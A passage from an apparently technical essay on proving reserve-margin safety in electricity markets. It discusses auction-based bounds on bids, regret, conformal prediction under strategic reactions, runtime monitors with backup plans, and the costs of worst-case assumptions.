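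Suppose a timber company stops bidding at $70,000, a rival wins at $100,000, and each new bid must be at least $5,000 higher than the last. The timber is worth at least $70,000 to the company and at most $105,000, or it would have bid again. Combining many auctions gives upper and lower limits on the distribution of bidders' values. These limits narrow to the true distribution if the standard model is right, but the model's precise estimate can fall outside them if it is slightly wrong.

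Similar assumptions for electricity would be that firms never sell below cost and never leave profitable power unsold. Neither assumption is reliable, because owners sometimes run plants at a loss overnight and small Texan firms have left profitable power unsold. Bidders in a timber auction hear each rival's bid and can respond, whereas a generator usually commits to its offer before it knows the price.

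Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, allowed for bidders who are still learning. They assumed that each bidder's regret is small. Regret is the extra profit per round that the bidder would have made by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight.

For example, a generator always offers 100 MW at €60/MWh. The price is €55 in half the hours and €70 in the rest, regardless of its offer, so it sells only in the €70 hours. If its regret is zero, its cost must be between €55 and €70. If its cost were €50, it would have earned another €500 in each €55 hour by selling then too, or €250 an hour on average. Allowing average regret of up to €250 an hour widens the range of possible costs to €50–€75.

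They applied the method to Microsoft's auctions for search advertisements. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings but regret well above zero on many others, which suggests that advertisers were still learning how to bid on those. A researcher who required small regret would have had to discard much of the data, as in Texas.

Regret is also a poor limit for safety because it is an average. If a hypothetical firm withholds 150 MW in 20 hours of the year and forgoes €10 on each megawatt-hour, it loses €30,000. Averaged over the year, that is about €3.40 an hour, less than a thousandth of its normal profit.

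Both methods infer what an item is worth or costs from observed bids, while a verifier has to reason from values and costs to bids that nobody has made yet. Weak assumptions can also lead to wide bounds. Nekipelov and colleagues remark that bounds like those of Haile and Tamer are often very wide in practice, although Haile and Tamer report that theirs can be tight.

### Ranges learned from past bids

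A modeller can instead estimate the range from past data, without modelling motives. The best-known method with a mathematical guarantee is conformal prediction. It starts with any forecasting model, measures the model's errors on data it was not trained on, and uses those errors to set the width of the range.

To apply this to the toy system, the verifier could forecast the total amount withheld in each of 99 past hours and record the errors. It would then sort the errors from smallest to largest and add the 95th to its next forecast. If the new hour is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th is at least 95 per cent. If the forecast is 50 MW and the 95th error is 30 MW, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the firms will withhold no more than 80 MW and the reserve rule will hold.

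The guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is bad, though the range will then be wide. It does require exchangeability, which means that the old hours and the new one would be equally likely to occur in any order. Guarding against rare failures also takes a lot of data. A 99.99 per cent guarantee needs at least 9,999 past hours, about 14 months, and with that many the method uses the largest error on record. Separate 95 per cent ranges for the three firms would be weaker than one for the total, because they guarantee only an 85 per cent chance that all three hold.

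Researchers have mostly applied the method to prices. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2025), a review, reports that it is well established for day-ahead markets but little studied for trading closer to delivery. *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation in ancillary service markets* (2026) is closer to the verifier's problem. It estimates a range for how much flexibility a group of households can deliver and uses that range to decide how much to offer the operator. But the uncertainty comes from loads, sunshine and batteries, not from a rival's trading decisions.

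Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested conformal prediction on British day-ahead prices for 2025. They started with a neural network whose 90 per cent ranges contained the actual price in 89.5 per cent of hours. Corrections based on the previous 60 days raised this share to the intended 90.0 per cent. But in the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200, they raised it only from 12 to 19 per cent.

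The guarantee holds on average across all hours, so a method can meet it while missing most of the expensive ones. In this case, the correction moved the range by the same amount in every hour, whether or not the hour was dangerous. Changing the forecasting model helped much more. A model that builds its ranges from past prices, including spikes, covered 71 per cent of the hours above £200, though it can't forecast a price higher than any in its training data.

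These figures could mislead, because a model that forecast a spike every day would cover every spike. The 71 per cent model didn't do this, since its ranges were on average only about 13 per cent wider than the network's. The equivalent test for a verifier would be to measure coverage of offers in hours with little spare capacity. It can identify those hours beforehand from forecasts of load and outages.

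### When the bidders react

A new market rule breaks exchangeability. If a neighbouring market opens tomorrow and pays €80, the 99 old hours contain no evidence about how much power will go there. Firms' reactions to the controller can also break exchangeability.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate that if such a reaction alters the probability of any event by at most one percentage point, coverage falls by at most one point. As with the error δ in a probability model, a loss of one point hardly affects a 95 per cent range, but it can raise the failure rate of a 99.99 per cent range about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.01 per cent.

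They then ask whether an operator could keep refitting its model until the behaviour settles, and calibrate the range there. The answer depends on *L*, the most that the probability of any event can change for each unit of change in the model. If *L* is below 1, the method works but needs about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data. That is four times when *L* is 0.5 and a hundred times when it is 0.9.

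If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee an informative range in every such market. The proof compares two markets that are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose the model forecasts how often a firm withholds power. In one market the firm withholds one percentage point more often than forecast, and in the other one point less often, so at a forecast of 50 per cent the true figures are 51 and 49. Each time the operator refits the model, the forecast moves a little further, until it settles at 99 per cent in one market and 1 per cent in the other. If the gap between the markets is small enough, the operator can't tell from the data which way the market is heading. A range that is safe for both markets has to include both withholding and not withholding, which makes it uninformative.

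This is a worst-case result, and a particular electricity market might be much easier. But the operator would need to know *L*, which it can't learn from bids made before the controller existed. Even when *L* is small, the guarantee applies only after behaviour has settled. When British firms began bidding for frequency response in 2005, their behaviour took about four years to settle.

Other researchers build the reaction into the method. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps its coverage when people alter their data in response to a model, where standard methods lose it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly as nearby agents respond to a more cautious controller, and gives conditions under which the process settles. Its tests simulated two or three agents avoiding collisions. Both methods need a model of how people react, which brings back some of the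 assumptions the learned range was supposed to avoid.

### Proving safety on a condition

The verifier can prove that if the offers total at least 1,100 MW, the reserve will be at least 200 MW. This proof doesn't require establishing that firms will offer that much. Instead, the operator checks the total every time offers arrive and switches to a backup plan if it is below 1,100 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe this arrangement for self-driving cars. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold, and they start a backup system if an assumption is about to fail. The backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules, and its world model relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

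An electricity market suits this approach unusually well because firms have to submit their offers before delivery. Suppose offers for noon close at 11 and total 1,000 MW, which is too little to maintain the required reserve. The operator has 150 MW of backup that can start in half an hour, so it calls on 100 MW to restore the reserve. If offers total 800 MW, the full backup brings supply to 950 MW. That is too little to meet the reserve rule but enough to meet a core rule that no customer loses power. The operator could then order an idle plant to run to rebuild the reserve.

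Under this arrangement, a bad forecast of bids usually raises costs without making the grid less safe. If the operator expects to need backup in 10 hours a year and needs it in 100, it pays more, but the proof still holds as long as the backup covers each shortfall. Predictions are still useful for deciding how much backup to buy. The largest shortfall that the plan must cover remains an assumption, but it is easier to defend if owners must obey direct instructions, because the operator then no longer has to allow for owners who would rather not run their plants, only for plants that can't run.

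A plant that needs four hours to start can't start in time if offers close only one hour ahead, so the operator would need an earlier warning or faster backup. A check on offers would also have missed the German shortfalls of June 2019, when some traders had sold power that did not exist. So the monitor also has to track measured output and grid frequency, and some of the backup has to respond within seconds or minutes.

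Firms will also bid with the backup plan in mind. Suppose a firm can offer its last 150 MW at a market price of €60/MWh, or withhold it and hope the operator instructs it to run at €200/MWh. If its marginal cost is €50/MWh, it makes €1,500 an hour by offering and €22,500 if the operator instructs it. Withholding pays if the firm expects an instruction more than one time in 15. The backup plan would then cause the shortages it was meant to cover. Paying instructed plants no more than they would have earned in the market removes this incentive.

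Some American operators already check bids and, when they decide that a plant or battery has local market power, replace its bid with a default. *On the Impact of Alternative Settlement Rules for State-of-Charge-Limited Resources* (2026) explains how this can cause problems with batteries. If the operator lowers a battery's bid to buy power, the battery may not charge. If it lowers the battery's offer to sell, the battery may run down too early. In California, changes to charging bids affect most batteries less than 1 per cent of the time, but they are more common in the sunny hours just before the evening peak, when batteries most need to charge. A verifier would therefore have to include the backup plan in the world model and check its effects on later hours.

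### Is the worst case too expensive?

Critics of worst-case sets can use the table to argue that customers would be paying for protection against a combination of bids that may never occur. If backup costs €5 an hour for each megawatt, 20 MW costs about €880,000 a year, while the 500 MW needed if firms may give up half their profit costs about €22 million.

The operator can avoid much of this cost by buying backup only for the hours when the load is high or plants are out of service. At night, when the load might be 600 MW, the toy system can lose 400 MW of offers and still keep its reserve. Each firm could withhold a third of its plant without breaking the rule.

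A limit on the total that firms withhold requires less backup than separate limits on each firm. If any firm may withhold 10 per cent but all three never do so together, the worst case is 80 MW and the rule holds without backup. The verifier would need a reason to believe that the three won't withhold together, and shared bidding software or a more profitable neighbouring market would be a reason to doubt it. The operator can also narrow the range of possible behaviour by paying firms to guarantee at least 370 MW each, with a penalty large enough to make them comply.

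Better statistics can reduce the cost a little further. In tests reported in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026), ordinary conformal prediction sets aimed at 90 per cent reliability achieved about 96 per cent, so they were more cautious than necessary. Sets calibrated to the operator's decisions came closer, at about 93 per cent.

A bound on bidding behaviour may have to allow some withholding, because honest bidders also withhold. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (2024) shows that battery operators hold back energy when later prices are uncertain, even if they are not trying to raise the price, and that this can lower the cost of running the whole system. A rule that forced them to offer all their energy now could leave their batteries empty in the evening.

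### Actions outside the set

Even a set that includes every possible bid leaves out actions that are not bids. Traders can sell power they don't have, buyers can hide demand, and utilities can stop paying. Adding such actions to the set would help, but nobody can show that the set is complete.

The verifier can partly avoid the problem by defining the set by physical effects. A set that covers the loss of any 150 MW remains valid whether the cause is a strategic bid, a false schedule or a cracked boiler. The monitor can also rely on physical effects, since a drop in frequency indicates missing power even if nobody anticipated the cause. This protects against new causes of a familiar effect, up to the size the operator has planned for.

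The guarantee fails if the event that cuts the ordinary supply also disables the backup. The 150 MW of backup adds nothing if it burns gas from the pipeline whose failure shut down the other plants, or if its owner is the firm that is withholding power. A backup contract that relied on California's insolvent utilities for payment would have failed in January 2001 along with the ordinary supply, unless someone had set the money aside in advance.
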